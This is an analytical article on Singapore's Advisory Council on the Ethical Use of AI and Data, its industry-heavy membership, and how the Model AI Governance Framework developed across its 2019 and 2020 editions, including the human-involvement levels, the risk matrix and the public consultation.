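# Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data

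## How the council was set up and who sat on it

The Singapore government set up the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data in 2018 to advise it on how companies should develop and use artificial intelligence. The council had eleven members, most of them company executives, and its chairman was V. K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General. It is known mainly for its part in the Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide for companies published in January 2019 and revised in January 2020.

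The council worked with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency established in 2016 that regulates telecommunications and media and develops Singapore's digital industries. Section 5 of the Personal Data Protection Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012 s 5*, also designates IMDA as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the regulator that administers the country's data protection law. IMDA and the PDPC are therefore legally the same body, although some papers on AI came out under one name and some under the other. This meant that the agency promoting the AI industry also regulated the personal data that much of the industry relies on.

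### The announcement of June 2018

S. Iswaran, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the council on 5 June 2018 at Innovfest Unbound, a technology conference in Singapore. Alongside it he announced a discussion paper by the PDPC on how companies might govern their own use of AI, and a five-year research programme at Singapore Management University (SMU). *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), IMDA's fact sheet for the day, describes the three initiatives as "interlinked". The council would use the paper to frame its deliberations, and SMU's research would support the council.

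IMDA said the initiatives would complement its existing business and talent programmes and help make Singapore "a leading hub for AI". Officials addressed ethics because they expected distrust to slow the AI business down. *How Singapore aims to ensure consumer trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview on the news site of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the fullest account of this reasoning. In it, Yeong Zee Kin, the IMDA executive in charge of data innovation and protection, said that consumers had concerns about decisions made by algorithms, but that if companies used AI responsibly, consumers would trust it and be willing to use products built on it. Yeong thought legislation was premature while the technology and its commercial use were both at an early stage, and that it could stifle innovation, but did not want to wait for something to go wrong before discussing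 the ethical and legal questions.

Tan Kiat How, the Commissioner of the PDPC, took the same position at a conference of privacy professionals that July. Tan (2018), *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC*, described a middle ground between strict data protection laws, which might make a country lose its reputation for being friendly to business, and silence from the regulator, which would leave the public suspicious. The council was meant to provide that middle ground by issuing voluntary guidance.

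A footnote in the fact sheet also loosely defines ethics as covering whether an AI's decisions are fair, transparent and explainable. This definition is narrow because it concerns how an AI system reaches a decision about a customer and leaves out whether a company should use AI for a given purpose at all.

Singapore was early in setting up an AI ethics council, but other governments were taking similar steps. *Singapore to form advisory council for ethical use of AI*, a briefing published the same month by the law firm CMS Holborn Asia, discussed the announcement alongside Britain's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the European Union's appointment of 52 experts to a high-level group on AI.

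### The research programme at Singapore Management University

SMU's law school won the research programme in a competition among Singapore's institutions of higher learning. On 24 September 2018 the school opened a Centre for AI and Data Governance to run the programme, with its dean, Goh Yihan, as the centre's first director. SMU (2018) reported a grant of S$4.5 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, the government's research funder. The centre began with eight projects. Three dealt with AI and society (trust, privacy and the labour force), three with particular industries (self-driving vehicles, dispute resolution and financial technology), and two with commercial questions about intellectual property and international trade.

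Tan had called the future centre "independent", which was partly fair because it sat inside a university and chose its own academic partners, including Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. But IMDA provided part of the funding, and the programme's stated tasks included supporting the council that advised IMDA.

### What the council could and could not do

The minister appointed the members to help IMDA talk to some companies' internal ethics boards, consumer advocates and private investors. IMDA would talk to the ethics boards about problems arising from commercial uses of AI, and to the advocates about what consumers expected and would accept. It wanted investors to weigh ethics when deciding which AI businesses to fund. The council would also help the government develop ethical standards, model frameworks, guidelines and codes of practice.

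Adopting any of these was voluntary. The announcements gave the council no power to make binding rules, investigate companies, hear complaints or impose penalties, and the government did not commit to following its advice. Yeong said the council's recommendations would inform the government on "any need for future regulation", which gave the council a possible, indirect influence on law.

Yeong described the council's subject as the use of data-driven technologies in the private sector, so its remit also excluded the government's own use of AI. Roland Bouffanais and Lim Sun Sun, two professors at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), had hoped for a wider remit. They welcomed the council in a *Business Times* article, written before the government had named the members and republished by SUTD as *Keep an eye on AI and Big Data* (2018). They wrote of "essential oversight",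 and one reason they gave was a planned network of smart lamp posts that would recognise faces and track people and vehicles, producing data for both public and private organisations. The council could advise only on how companies used such data.

Officials also differed a little on who would write the framework. Yeong said one of the council's first tasks was to expand the PDPC's discussion paper into a model framework for industry, which would make the council an author. Tan told the privacy conference that the PDPC would work with the council to convert the paper, which suggests a role closer to an adviser. The difference affects how much of the eventual framework can be credited to the council.

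IMDA planned two further bodies to help the council, a Legal and Technical Expert Panel and a Panel of International Experts, but there is no good evidence that either was formed. By the end of August the agency had stopped using the names, and wrote only that a secretariat would support the council and that members could draw on technical, legal, ethics and international experts, as well as representatives of consumers and civil society. No list of members for either panel appears to have been published. SMU's centre announced its own expert panel of sixteen, which is easy to confuse with the ones IMDA planned. Its members included professors from Leiden, Ottawa and the London School of Economics, and people from Microsoft and the Singapore bank DBS, which each also had a seat on the council.

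### The chairman

Rajah graduated from the National University of Singapore in 1982 and joined the law firm Rajah & Tann the next year, according to *Masters of the Bench*, the directory of Middle Temple, a London legal society that elected him an honorary member. He was the firm's managing partner from 1986 to 2003, and in 1997 became Senior Counsel, a title for leading advocates. He joined the bench as a judicial commissioner in January 2004, became a full judge of the Supreme Court that November, and moved up to the Court of Appeal in 2007. From June 2014 to January 2017 he was Attorney-General, the government's chief legal adviser and public prosecutor.

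By the time he came to lead the council, he had returned to private practice as an arbitrator, settling commercial disputes outside the courts. He worked at Essex Court Chambers Duxton, which the legal news site Bar & Bench described as the first Singapore practice on a pure chambers model, in which each member works independently under a shared name. His career had no evident link to computing, but it gave him long experience of hearing out parties with opposed interests, which was of some use on a council that included representatives of Google, Microsoft and Alibaba.

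Rajah publicly called the opening of SMU's centre "a significant event" and said the university could use the centre to offer "critical thought leadership" to policy makers in Singapore and abroad. He did not say then what companies should do.

### The eleven members

The government named the rest of the council on 30 August 2018, at the first anniversary of AI Singapore, the national AI research programme. The table takes the members' posts from IMDA's release that day, *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and groups the members by the kind of organisation they came from.

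| Group | Member | Post on 30 August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | V. K. Rajah | Senior Counsel, Essex Court Chambers Duxton |
| Technology suppliers | Jenni Aldrich | Asia Pacific Vice President of Legal, Google |
| | Andreas Ebert | Worldwide National Technology Officer, Microsoft |
| | Sara Yu Siying | Vice President, Deputy General Counsel and Partner, Alibaba Group |
| Banking and investment | Piyush Gupta | Chief Executive Officer, DBS Group |
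| | Chia Song Hwee | President and Chief Operating Officer, Temasek International |
| | Amit Anand | Co-founder and Managing Partner, Jungle Ventures |
| Start-ups | Chen Wei | Chief Operating Officer, Social Credits |
| | Hamidah Aidillah Mustafa | Founder, Parrot Social |
| Academic and public sector | Chan Heng Chee | Professor; Chairman, Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, Singapore University of Technology and Design |
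| | Peter Ho | Chairman, National Supercomputing Centre Steering Committee |

Eight of the eleven members worked for companies. Two came from investors, a group the council was supposed to persuade: Temasek is the Singapore state's investment company, and Jungle Ventures is a venture capital firm. Two of the three technology suppliers sent lawyers. Bouffanais and Lim had asked for "domain experts from academia and industry", but the government did not follow their advice on academics. The only professor, Chan, is a political scientist and former ambassador to the United States, and no member held a post as an AI researcher.

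### Who were the "advocates of social and consumer interests"?

IMDA sorted the members differently. Its August release listed three kinds: international leaders in the field (it gave Google, Microsoft and Alibaba as examples); "advocates of social and consumer interests"; and the heads of local companies that wanted to use AI. In *Speech by Minister S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, Iswaran (2018) mentioned "advocates of consumer interests" and then read out the names without indicating which of them he meant. When the council first met that November, IMDA used the phrase again in *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*, and again did not say which members it described.

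The list contains no officer of a consumer association, a charity or a campaign group. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba account for the international leaders, and DBS, Temasek, Jungle Ventures and the two start-ups can all be counted as local companies, so by elimination the advocates would be Chan, Ho and the chairman. All three had served the public in senior posts, Ho as head of Singapore's civil service, and could reasonably claim to speak for society at large. But representing the state or judging its disputes is different work from taking up customers' complaints against companies.

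Hamidah Mustafa is another candidate, since her company, Parrot Social, studies consumers. WEConnect International's *Hamidah Mustafa*, a profile from 2025 or later, describes it as an AI-powered consumer intelligence firm. It tracks what people think, feel and want to buy, in more than 180 languages, to help clients segment their audiences and find more customers. She would know a good deal about consumers, but her clients are the companies that sell to them. It is harder to establish what Social Credits did, or whether Chen Wei had any record of speaking for the public.

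The posts listed for members do not support IMDA's phrase, though it may still have been accurate in a loose sense, because people can press for consumers' interests without holding a post that requires it. In June, Iswaran (2018), in *Speech by Mr S Iswaran, Minister for Communications and Information*, had promised members "who can provide consumers' and societal perspectives", a less demanding description that Chan and Ho easily meet. Under its mandate, the council was to consult consumer advocates as outside parties.

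### Was the balance right?

There was a decent argument for filling the council with business people. Bouffanais and Lim thought that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, had advanced beyond policy makers' ability to assess it, and that a council would need people who understood the technology. Members from business could explain what suppliers' systems can do and what happens when a bank, for example, uses one to deal with customers. Tan wanted the council to be an "effective barometer of business needs and ground sentiments", which would be difficult without businesses on it. Voluntary rules also work only if companies choose to follow them, and companies are more likely to adopt guidance that the head of DBS has helped to shape than guidance that a regulator issues without warning. CMS Holborn Asia expected companies to look for a chance to make their voices heard and to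 watch that new frameworks did not "unduly stifle innovation".

The argument against including these companies is that they were advising on guidance for themselves and their customers. Such a firm has reason to favour duties it already meets and resist those that would cost it money. It can do so in good faith, because its own practice will seem reasonable to it. A supplier may also prefer guidance that puts the burden on whoever deploys a system rather than whoever built it. Bouffanais and Lim, despite their enthusiasm, had worried that a vast share of the world's data was in the hands of "powerful corporations, beyond the control of any state", and three of the largest such corporations then took seats on the council.

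The council's tilt towards industry could matter even though the council could not bind anyone, because its advice was not limited to voluntary guidance. Yeong expected it to inform the government's view on whether regulation was needed. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba had a clear commercial interest in that question, while the people whom an AI system might turn down for a loan or a job had no representative of their own on the council. Adding one or two members from consumer or civil society groups would not have reduced the council's business knowledge. The government relied on consultation instead. Iswaran said in August that the council would consult businesses, trade associations and consumers widely, and there were later complaints about who was consulted.

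## The first Model Framework, January 2019

The council's first substantial job was to help turn the PDPC's discussion paper into guidance that companies could follow. The PDPC had released the paper when the chairman was the council's only member, so the differences between the paper and the later Model Framework give some idea of what the council might have changed.

### The discussion paper of June 2018

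The PDPC shared Yeong's doubts about early legislation, and its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018) argued for "light-touch" governance. The regulator hoped companies and trade associations would write their own voluntary codes. The paper proposed two principles: decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. "Human-centric" mainly meant that AI should help people and not harm them, and harm included psychological, emotional and economic harm as well as physical injury.

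The paper then set out a framework in four stages. A company would first set its objectives, such as being able to explain its systems and account for its data. It would then choose internal governance measures, plan how to deal with consumers, and finally decide how far to rely on AI by weighing the probability and severity of harm. The paper presented much of this as open questions and options. The PDPC thanked thirteen public bodies and nine outside contributors for their feedback. Most of the outside contributors were technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services.

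### From the council's first meeting to Davos

The regulator, PDPC, used its web page for *Discussion Paper Artificial Intelligence and Personal Data* to invite readers to join discussions that the council would organise. The council first met on 30 November 2018, according to Singapore Management University's *Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council*. In *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, a speech written for the head of the university's AI centre, Remolina and Seah (2019) describe a six-month consultation that began in June 2018. If those dates are right, nearly all of the consultation took place before the council's first meeting.

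According to IMDA's brief account of the meeting, members discussed the June paper, made "many suggestions" for improving the draft framework and called for wider consultation on it. IMDA promised an updated draft soon but did not publish the suggestions or say who made them.

The first edition of the Model Framework came out on 23 January 2019, less than eight weeks later. Iswaran, the minister, announced it at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. IMDA offered the text for public consultation and for companies to try out (*Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework*, 2019). Rajah supported the release and said the council would review the comments and propose improvements for the next edition.

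Most of the text probably existed by the time the council met. IMDA was already calling it a "draft model framework", and eight weeks is a short time to rewrite a document of almost fifty pages. In IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019), Iswaran called the framework an outcome of consultation with industry and expected companies to find most or all of it in line with what they already thought important. He meant to reassure businesses that might otherwise avoid Singapore, but his remarks also suggest that the framework would require little of companies that were already careful.

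### Two principles and four areas

The PDPC kept both principles in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019). It conceded that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, but asked companies to strive for them. It organised its practical advice into four areas.

For internal governance, the Model Framework advises companies to give named staff or departments responsibility for each stage of an AI system's use, train them, and make sure that problems reach the right level of management. Companies can use their existing structures, for instance by adding AI to their ordinary risk management. The PDPC considered the support of top management and the board crucial.

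To choose a decision-making model, a company weighs its commercial aims against the risks of using AI and decides how much human involvement it needs. Some risks appear only when many people rely on the same system. If enough investors follow one stock-picking algorithm, they may buy and sell together and make the market less stable. The PDPC told companies to weigh these aims and risks according to their own corporate values, and allowed them to depart from those values if they did so consciously and recorded why. This makes the advice easy to fit into an existing business, but it sets a low standard for companies whose values are undemanding.

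Operations management is the longest and most technical area. Companies should know where their data came from and how it has changed, and check it for bias. The PDPC gave the example of a face recognition system trained only on Asian faces and then used on a mixed population. Companies should train a model on one set of data and test it on another, and can compare results across demographic groups. They should keep records that let someone reconstruct how the system reached a decision, and continue monitoring the system after launch, because a model can learn accidental features of its training environment. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to avoid people only if they wear white lab coats.

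Under the fourth area, customer relations, companies should disclose in general terms that they use AI, decide what explanations to give, and provide a way for people to send feedback and correct their personal data. They should also consider whether to let customers opt out of AI decisions or ask for a review.

The PDPC did not address legal liability, intellectual property, unequal access to AI products, or AI's effects on employment and competition, and referred these subjects to SMU's centre and other forums. It compiled a glossary of existing ethical principles, including human rights and sustainability, from which companies could choose when writing their own, rather than add another set to the many already in circulation. The framework is a guide to using AI responsibly once a company has decided to use it, although the PDPC did advise considering alternatives where the cost of using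 AI ethically exceeds the expected benefit.

### What changed, and how much was the council's doing?

IMDA described the main change as replacing areas for companies to consider with measures they could carry out, which is broadly right. The PDPC made operations management a separate area, moved the choice of decision-making model from last to second, and added far more detail on data. The table compares some of the specific advice.

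| Subject | Discussion paper, June 2018 | First edition, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf software | Companies using it could draw on the paper to understand its risks | Not intended for companies whose updated packages merely happen to include AI |
| Systems that nobody can explain | Verify that the system performs as expected, within technical and ethical limits | Consider documenting that it gives consistent results in the same situation |
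| Opting out | Consider offering it | Weigh six factors before deciding whether to offer it |
| Review of fully automated decisions | An avenue for review "could be reasonable" | Review by a person on request is reasonable if the decision has a material effect |
| Bias in data | Find it and address it | Two common types of bias, with examples and ways to reduce them |

The changes helped customers by making the advice on human review firmer, but arguably hurt them where nobody can explain a system, since a system can be consistent and still be wrong every time. The PDPC itself warned that repeatability was not equivalent to explainability.

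The first edition also shifted responsibility from AI developers towards the companies that deploy AI, which were its main audience. The PDPC's discussion paper had said that developers should be accountable for their algorithms and could design them to be explainable, whereas the first edition mentions suppliers mostly as people to ask for help in explaining a product. This shift suited suppliers, three of which had executives on the council, but there is no published evidence that those members asked for it, and suppliers had other ways to reach the PDPC.

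The public consultation is the change that best fits the council's known advice. The council requested it in November, and the government opened it in January. The government may already have been willing to consult, however, as IMDA had described the June paper as a "living document" from the start. None of the changes in the table can be traced to the council, though it may well have influenced some.

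The first edition also presents the council as an adviser. The PDPC "proposes" the framework with advice from the council, and the PDPC and IMDA share the copyright. A year later, the Ministry of Communications and Information told Parliament in a written answer that the council had "obtained industry views" and advised the government on developing and updating the framework, but it did not specify the views or the advice (MCI, 2020).

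Separating the council's influence from that of its members' employers is even harder. The PDPC thanked nineteen organisations, none of them a consumer group, for feedback on the first edition. Three of the nineteen, DBS, Microsoft Asia and Temasek International, belonged to corporate groups with an executive on the council. A suggestion from one of these companies could have come through the council or through the company's own feedback.

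### Three levels of human involvement

The PDPC distinguished three ways of dividing a decision between a person and an AI system, and gave an everyday example of each.

With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and none takes effect until a person acts. A doctor might use AI to list possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, but the doctor makes the final decision. For this to work, the system has to give the doctor enough information to judge its suggestions, such as the factors it used and the weight it gave them.

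With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it. The framework's example is a system that suggests products to shoppers based on their profiles and past behaviour.

Human-over-the-loop lies between these. In the first edition, it means that a person can adjust the system's parameters while it runs, as a driver using satellite navigation can change the route to avoid congestion without reprogramming the device. The example is a little awkward because the driver also picks the route and steers the car, and so has more control than someone supervising a machine. The PDPC later widened the definition in *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), where the person supervises the AI and can take over when something unexpected happens.

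These labels describe who acts but do not guarantee that the person exercises much judgment. A doctor who accepts every suggestion the system makes is still "in the loop". The requirement to give the doctor enough information helps, but the PDPC did not say how a company should check whether its staff ever disagree with the system.

### The probability-severity matrix

To choose among the three levels of human involvement, a company uses a two-by-two grid. It rates how severe the harm to an individual would be if the decision went wrong, and how likely that harm is, each as high or low. It then picks the level that matches the combination of ratings.

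The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations, using each customer's browsing and purchases. The shop defines harm as recommending something that does not meet the customer's perceived needs. The severity is low, since customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability could be high or low, depending on how good the system is. The shop therefore leaves humans out of the loop.

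This answer depends only on the low severity, so the shop does not need to know the probability of a poor recommendation. The example therefore tests only half of the matrix.

The PDPC then added that the system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, and that the shop should consider adjusting it as concern about diabetes grows. This is a sensible reason for regular reviews, but it also changes what counts as harm. Years of well-aimed recommendations for sugary drinks might damage a shopper's health, which is more serious than the brief distraction of an unwanted recommendation. A shop that had counted this harm at the start might have rated the severity differently. How well the matrix works therefore depends on the list of harms, which the company draws up itself.

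The PDPC set no thresholds for high and low probability or severity of harm, and left companies to define harm and calculate both ratings according to their sector. It specified a level of human involvement only for the food shop. Its closest guidance elsewhere was a rule that a person must be able to take control of a safety-critical system or, failing that, shut it down safely. The discussion paper had suggested that a human in the loop might be appropriate when both probability and severity were high, but the first edition omitted this suggestion.

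Readers filled the gap in different ways. The law firm WongPartnership's guide, *Introduction of a Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), suggested a human in the loop for safety-critical systems, although the PDPC's rule that a person can take control is closer to human-over-the-loop. The guide also reserved human-out-of-the-loop for cases where severity and probability are both low, which is stricter than the food shop example. Remolina and Seah wrote that a human should always make the final call in matters of life and death. These positions are reasonable, but the PDPC had not adopted them in the text.

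In a footnote to its press material, *Example of Recommendation*, IMDA acknowledged that the shop was a simple illustration and that other cases would involve "challenging and complex ethical dilemmas". It suggested that companies test the method on those cases themselves.

### A harder case: the refused loan

Bank lending is a good test of the matrix because the PDPC mentioned lending several times in the first edition but never applied the matrix to it. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on personal loan applications and rejects someone who would have repaid.

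The bank must first rate the severity. The PDPC ranked the impact of an automated loan decision below that of a medical diagnosis. It noted that an applicant may be able to reverse a refusal by providing more evidence of creditworthiness, but also that a poor credit rating can lead other lenders to refuse the same person. A refusal may only inconvenience an applicant with savings, but it could be disastrous for one who needs the money to keep a business open.

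Probability is no easier to judge than severity. If the system wrongly refuses two in every hundred creditworthy applicants, one bank might call that low and another, with a million customers, might call it high, and both would be following the framework. The framework also doesn't specify whether a loan officer should approve each decision, supervise the system or stay out of it when severity is high and probability is low.

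The advice on customer relations is more useful to the applicant. The PDPC said that an ordinary person may not understand a technical account of an algorithm, and suggested telling the applicant what would have changed the result: "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation. It gives the applicant something to act on, and the bank does not have to reveal how its model works.

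But it does not show that the bank was right to weigh debt so heavily or had the correct figure for the debt. Several other changes may also have produced a loan, and the bank chooses which to mention. To check for discrimination, the bank would instead need to test whether the decision would have been the same had the applicant belonged to another demographic group, which the PDPC also recommended. The PDPC accepted that companies might have good reason to withhold details of an algorithm, for example to protect trade secrets or prevent fraud.

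The bank would consider six factors in deciding whether to let the applicant ask for a human decision instead: the degree of harm, whether the harm can be reversed, whether there is another way to decide, what that would cost, how inefficient it would be to run two systems, and whether it is technically feasible. Several of these factors concern the bank's convenience, so a bank that had just replaced its loan officers with software could easily conclude that an opt-out was impractical. If it did, it should consider another remedy, such as a review.

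The advice is firmest on when a person should review a decision. If the decision was fully automated and has a material effect on the applicant, as a refused loan normally would, it is reasonable for the bank to provide a review by a person on request. But if a loan officer confirmed the refusal before the bank sent it, the PDPC considered that a person had already reviewed it, which made it "no different than a non-AI decision". An applicant whose file an officer looked at only briefly could therefore have a weaker claim to a review than one whom a machine refused without any human check. This is the least satisfactory part of the advice, because people who approve a computer's recommendations all day may stop questioning them.

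All of this depends on the bank choosing to follow the framework. WongPartnership contrasted the framework with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That right might not help every borrower, because it has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract. But a European bank has to justify relying on an exception. A bank in Singapore would also have had guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator. The authority had worked with the PDPC on the discussion paper, and in November 2018 it issued its own principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in finance.

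### The hospital-bill estimator

The first edition includes one full case study from a real business. UCARE.AI, a Singapore start-up, built a system that estimates a patient's hospital bill before admission. Parkway Pantai, a private healthcare group, used it in four Singapore hospitals. The annex describes a fourfold improvement in accuracy over the group's previous system.

The claim came from the companies, and the PDPC cited no independent evaluation. The annex presents UCARE.AI's own account of its methods and ends with the company's contact address. Koh reported the two companies' announcement that estimates were now 82 per cent accurate on average, up 60 percentage points (*Parkway Pantai hospitals launch AI-powered predictive hospital bill estimation system in Singapore*). Navarro (2020) gave the rise as 23 to 82 per cent in *Keeping a close AI on the future*, a feature for IMDA.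 The higher figure is about three and a half times the lower, so "fourfold" was a generous rounding.

The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Ziyou Yan, who presented the system for UCARE.AI at a conference, reported that it had cut the average absolute gap between estimate and bill by 55 per cent. That is a real achievement, but it sounds more modest than quadrupling the accuracy. Yan added that the team had deliberately tilted the system towards overestimates to manage patients' expectations. Patients would usually prefer a bill below the estimate to one above it, though an estimate that is too high might put some people off treatment.

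A later poster from IHH, Parkway's parent group, makes the starting figure harder to interpret. *Building patient trust through accurate bill estimates* (2024) reports that a tool called FeeAdvisor.ai raised accuracy from 23 to 87 per cent between February 2023 and January 2024, but does not name the system the tool replaced. A starting point of 23 per cent is odd if the earlier system had already reached 82, though the group may have reused the old baseline or measured different cases.

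The UCARE.AI case is a weak demonstration of the Model Framework. The PDPC used it to illustrate how a company could adopt the framework, but UCARE.AI did not work through the four areas or place its system in the matrix. It called the system human-out-of-the-loop and then described a manual override, which the PDPC's definition of that level rules out. Council members, or anyone else who checked the annex against the definitions twenty pages earlier, could have caught this contradiction. The company also argued that automation would effectively remove discrimination by income or insurance coverage, although the PDPC had warned in the main text that a model built on biased data can discriminate. The second edition, PDPC's *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), has no such annex.

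## The public consultation and the second edition, January 2020

The PDPC published the second edition of the Model Framework on 21 January 2020, a year after the first. Singapore launched both editions at Davos. Between the two, companies tried out the framework and members of the public sent in comments. One group of volunteers put its comments online, so readers can compare its requests with the PDPC's changes.

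### The Working Group's response

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), dated 26 June, is an annotated copy of the first edition with general recommendations at the front. Its nine contributors had met regularly for three months. Four came from Effective Altruism SG, the Singapore branch of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and three from DataKind SG, whose volunteers do data science for charities. The others were a doctoral student in mathematics and a research associate at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance. The group did not represent any company, though one member worked in the research programme that IMDA had helped to fund.

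The group welcomed the framework, but most of its proposals would have broadened the framework and made it more demanding. It first criticised the PDPC's description of AI as technologies that "simulate human traits" such as reasoning and learning, which it thought would not help a company decide whether the guidance applied to its software. The group preferred to define AI as machine-based technologies that assist or replace human capabilities in pursuit of objectives that people set. It also wanted the definition to mention that AI is risky because it often acts with some autonomy, people cannot fully interpret it, and companies use it at speed or at scale. It added that much of the first edition dealt only with decisions, although chatbots, translation software and image generators do not obviously make any.

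The group also wanted a fuller account of harm. It borrowed a distinction from Kate Crawford, a researcher at the AI Now Institute. Harms of allocation, the only kind the PDPC had written about, occur when a system unfairly denies people something, such as a loan. Harms of representation occur when a system stereotypes or ignores people, as when voice software understands only American or British accents. Harms of representation may cost nobody money at first, but the group argued that they shape attitudes, which later lead to unfair allocation.

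The group's third concern was that the PDPC had barely explained its principles. It said "human-centric" was so vague that a company could apply it to cigarette advertising based on a very good understanding of smokers. The group suggested asking what a well-intentioned company might build that would *not* be human-centric. If nobody can think of an example, the word rules nothing out. The group also wanted companies to measure fairness, transparency and explainability, and thought the PDPC could collect samples of their data and decisions to check compliance. Such checks would have moved the voluntary guide closer to supervision.

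The first edition listed building consumer confidence as one of its two objectives. The group wanted it to add that companies have a social responsibility to avoid causing harm, and to bear some of the cost when their AI causes it. This would require more of companies, because they can win their customers' confidence without behaving well towards anyone else.

The group's most interesting argument was that a company that follows the framework may lose business to one that does not, because checking an AI system takes time and money. A company that expects its rivals to ignore the guidance therefore has a reason to ignore it too, even if it would prefer that everyone complied. The group suggested that the PDPC hold meetings where companies would show one another that they were able and willing to follow the framework. Meetings alone would probably not solve the problem, since a company could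 attend and still skimp on checks, but the group had identified a real weakness in voluntary guidance.

### Whom did the PDPC thank?

The group complained that the first edition's acknowledgements listed "only corporations and trade organizations". It asked the PDPC to seek out academics and civil society, and suggested citizen juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence and give their views.

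The complaint was essentially accurate. The first edition thanks sixteen companies, two trade associations and AsiaDPO, a network of data protection officers. It lists no academics, but the list may be incomplete, since Iswaran wrote in the foreword that academics were also consulted.

| Thanked for feedback | Organisations |
|---|---|
| In both editions (18) | AIG Asia Pacific Insurance, Asia Cloud Computing Association, AsiaDPO, BSA, DBS, Element AI, Facebook, Grab, IBM Asia Pacific, Mastercard, Microsoft Asia, MSD, OCBC Bank, Salesforce, Standard Chartered Bank, Telenor Group, Temasek International, UCARE.AI |
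| In the first only (1) | Fullerton Systems and Services |
| In the second only (20) | A*STAR, Accenture, Apple, Cambrian AI, CUJO AI, Data Synergies, Emerging Technologies Policy Forum, Fountain Court Chambers, Google, Great Eastern, GSK, LawTech.Asia, Non-Profit Working Group on AI, PwC, pymetrics, Singtel, Suade Labs, Symphony AyasdiAI, Tookitaki, Untangle AI |

The second list is twice as long and a little more varied. It includes the Working Group and A*STAR, the government's research agency, but most of the additions are companies. It still contains no university or consumer association. DBS, Microsoft and Temasek, which had executives on the council, appear in both lists, and Google joins them in the second.

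### What the PDPC changed

The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* keeps the two principles, the four areas and the probability-severity matrix. The PDPC revised the definition of human-over-the-loop to include the supervisor's power to take control, but kept the awkward example of the driver using satellite navigation.

In a footnote, the PDPC also added three factors that a company might weigh alongside the probability and severity of harm: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), its reversibility, and the feasibility of human involvement. Reversibility would help in the case of the refused loan, because the bank would have to ask how easily the applicant could undo the refusal. Feasibility differs from the other two because it does not describe the harm itself. Nobody can approve every order in high-speed trading, one of the PDPC's examples,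 but that does not make the trading safer.

The PDPC's summary of its changes omits some deletions. The first edition ranked the impact of a loan decision below that of a medical diagnosis. The second edition instead compares diagnosis with a product recommendation, an easier comparison to defend. The PDPC also removed the warning about sugary drinks from the food shop example, which was the only hint that the shop might have defined harm too narrowly.

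The longest additions are technical. Robustness is a system's ability to handle errors and bad input, and the PDPC suggested testing for it with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Reproducibility means that an independent team can get the same results by following the company's documentation. Auditability is a system's readiness for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design. The PDPC considered robustness, explainability and regular tuning basic enough for general use, but thought that reproducibility and auditability took more resources and might suit only particular features.

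The PDPC was less keen on algorithm audits, meaning technical investigations of how an algorithm works. Its summary limited them to cases where a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation. Out-Law's *Singapore updates AI use guidance in digital Davos push*, a law firm's news report, counted this among the main changes, but it was a small one. The first edition had already tied audits to a regulator's request, and both editions allow a supplier to carry one out to help a customer answer such a request. The PDPC mainly added the reference to forensic investigations and more advice on protecting trade secrets. The new advice on auditability makes clear that a company can still voluntarily invite outside auditors to assess its system.

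### Did the Working Group make a difference?

The table sets some of the group's other comments beside the second edition.

| Working Group, June 2019 | Second edition, January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Cover AI that does not learn from data | Applies mainly to machine learning |
| Give guidance on off-the-shelf packages | Still not intended for updated packages that happen to include AI |
| Address cyberattacks | Still excludes catastrophic failure from cyberattacks, but adds testing with hostile inputs |
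| Rename the section on decision-making models "Assessing Risk and Calibrating Human Oversight" | Renamed "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making" |
| Train staff in ethics as well as technology | Train staff to manage bias and to know AI's risks and limitations |
| Hold AI to at least the same ethical standards as people | Apply the same standards of disclosure to AI and human decisions |
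| Divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply a system | Obtain information from suppliers about data, models and safeguards |
| Name events that would trigger an audit, such as gross favouritism towards one group | No such triggers |

The group's comments and the PDPC's changes match most closely on human review. The first edition treated any decision confirmed by a person as already reviewed. The group objected that the AI may already have narrowed the person's options, and that people can become complacent when a machine does most of the work. It warned the PDPC against categorically ruling out reviews of such decisions. The PDPC deleted the passage and also suggested a channel for consumers to contest certain AI decisions, which the group had requested too.

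This resemblance does not prove influence. The PDPC thanked the group, so it had presumably read the comments, but it did not explain who had prompted each change, and other people may have made the same objection. The group had itself taken ideas from the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the OECD, and Iswaran's foreword credits feedback from Singapore's work with expert groups at the OECD and the European Commission. Robustness and auditability were already in the first edition's glossary.

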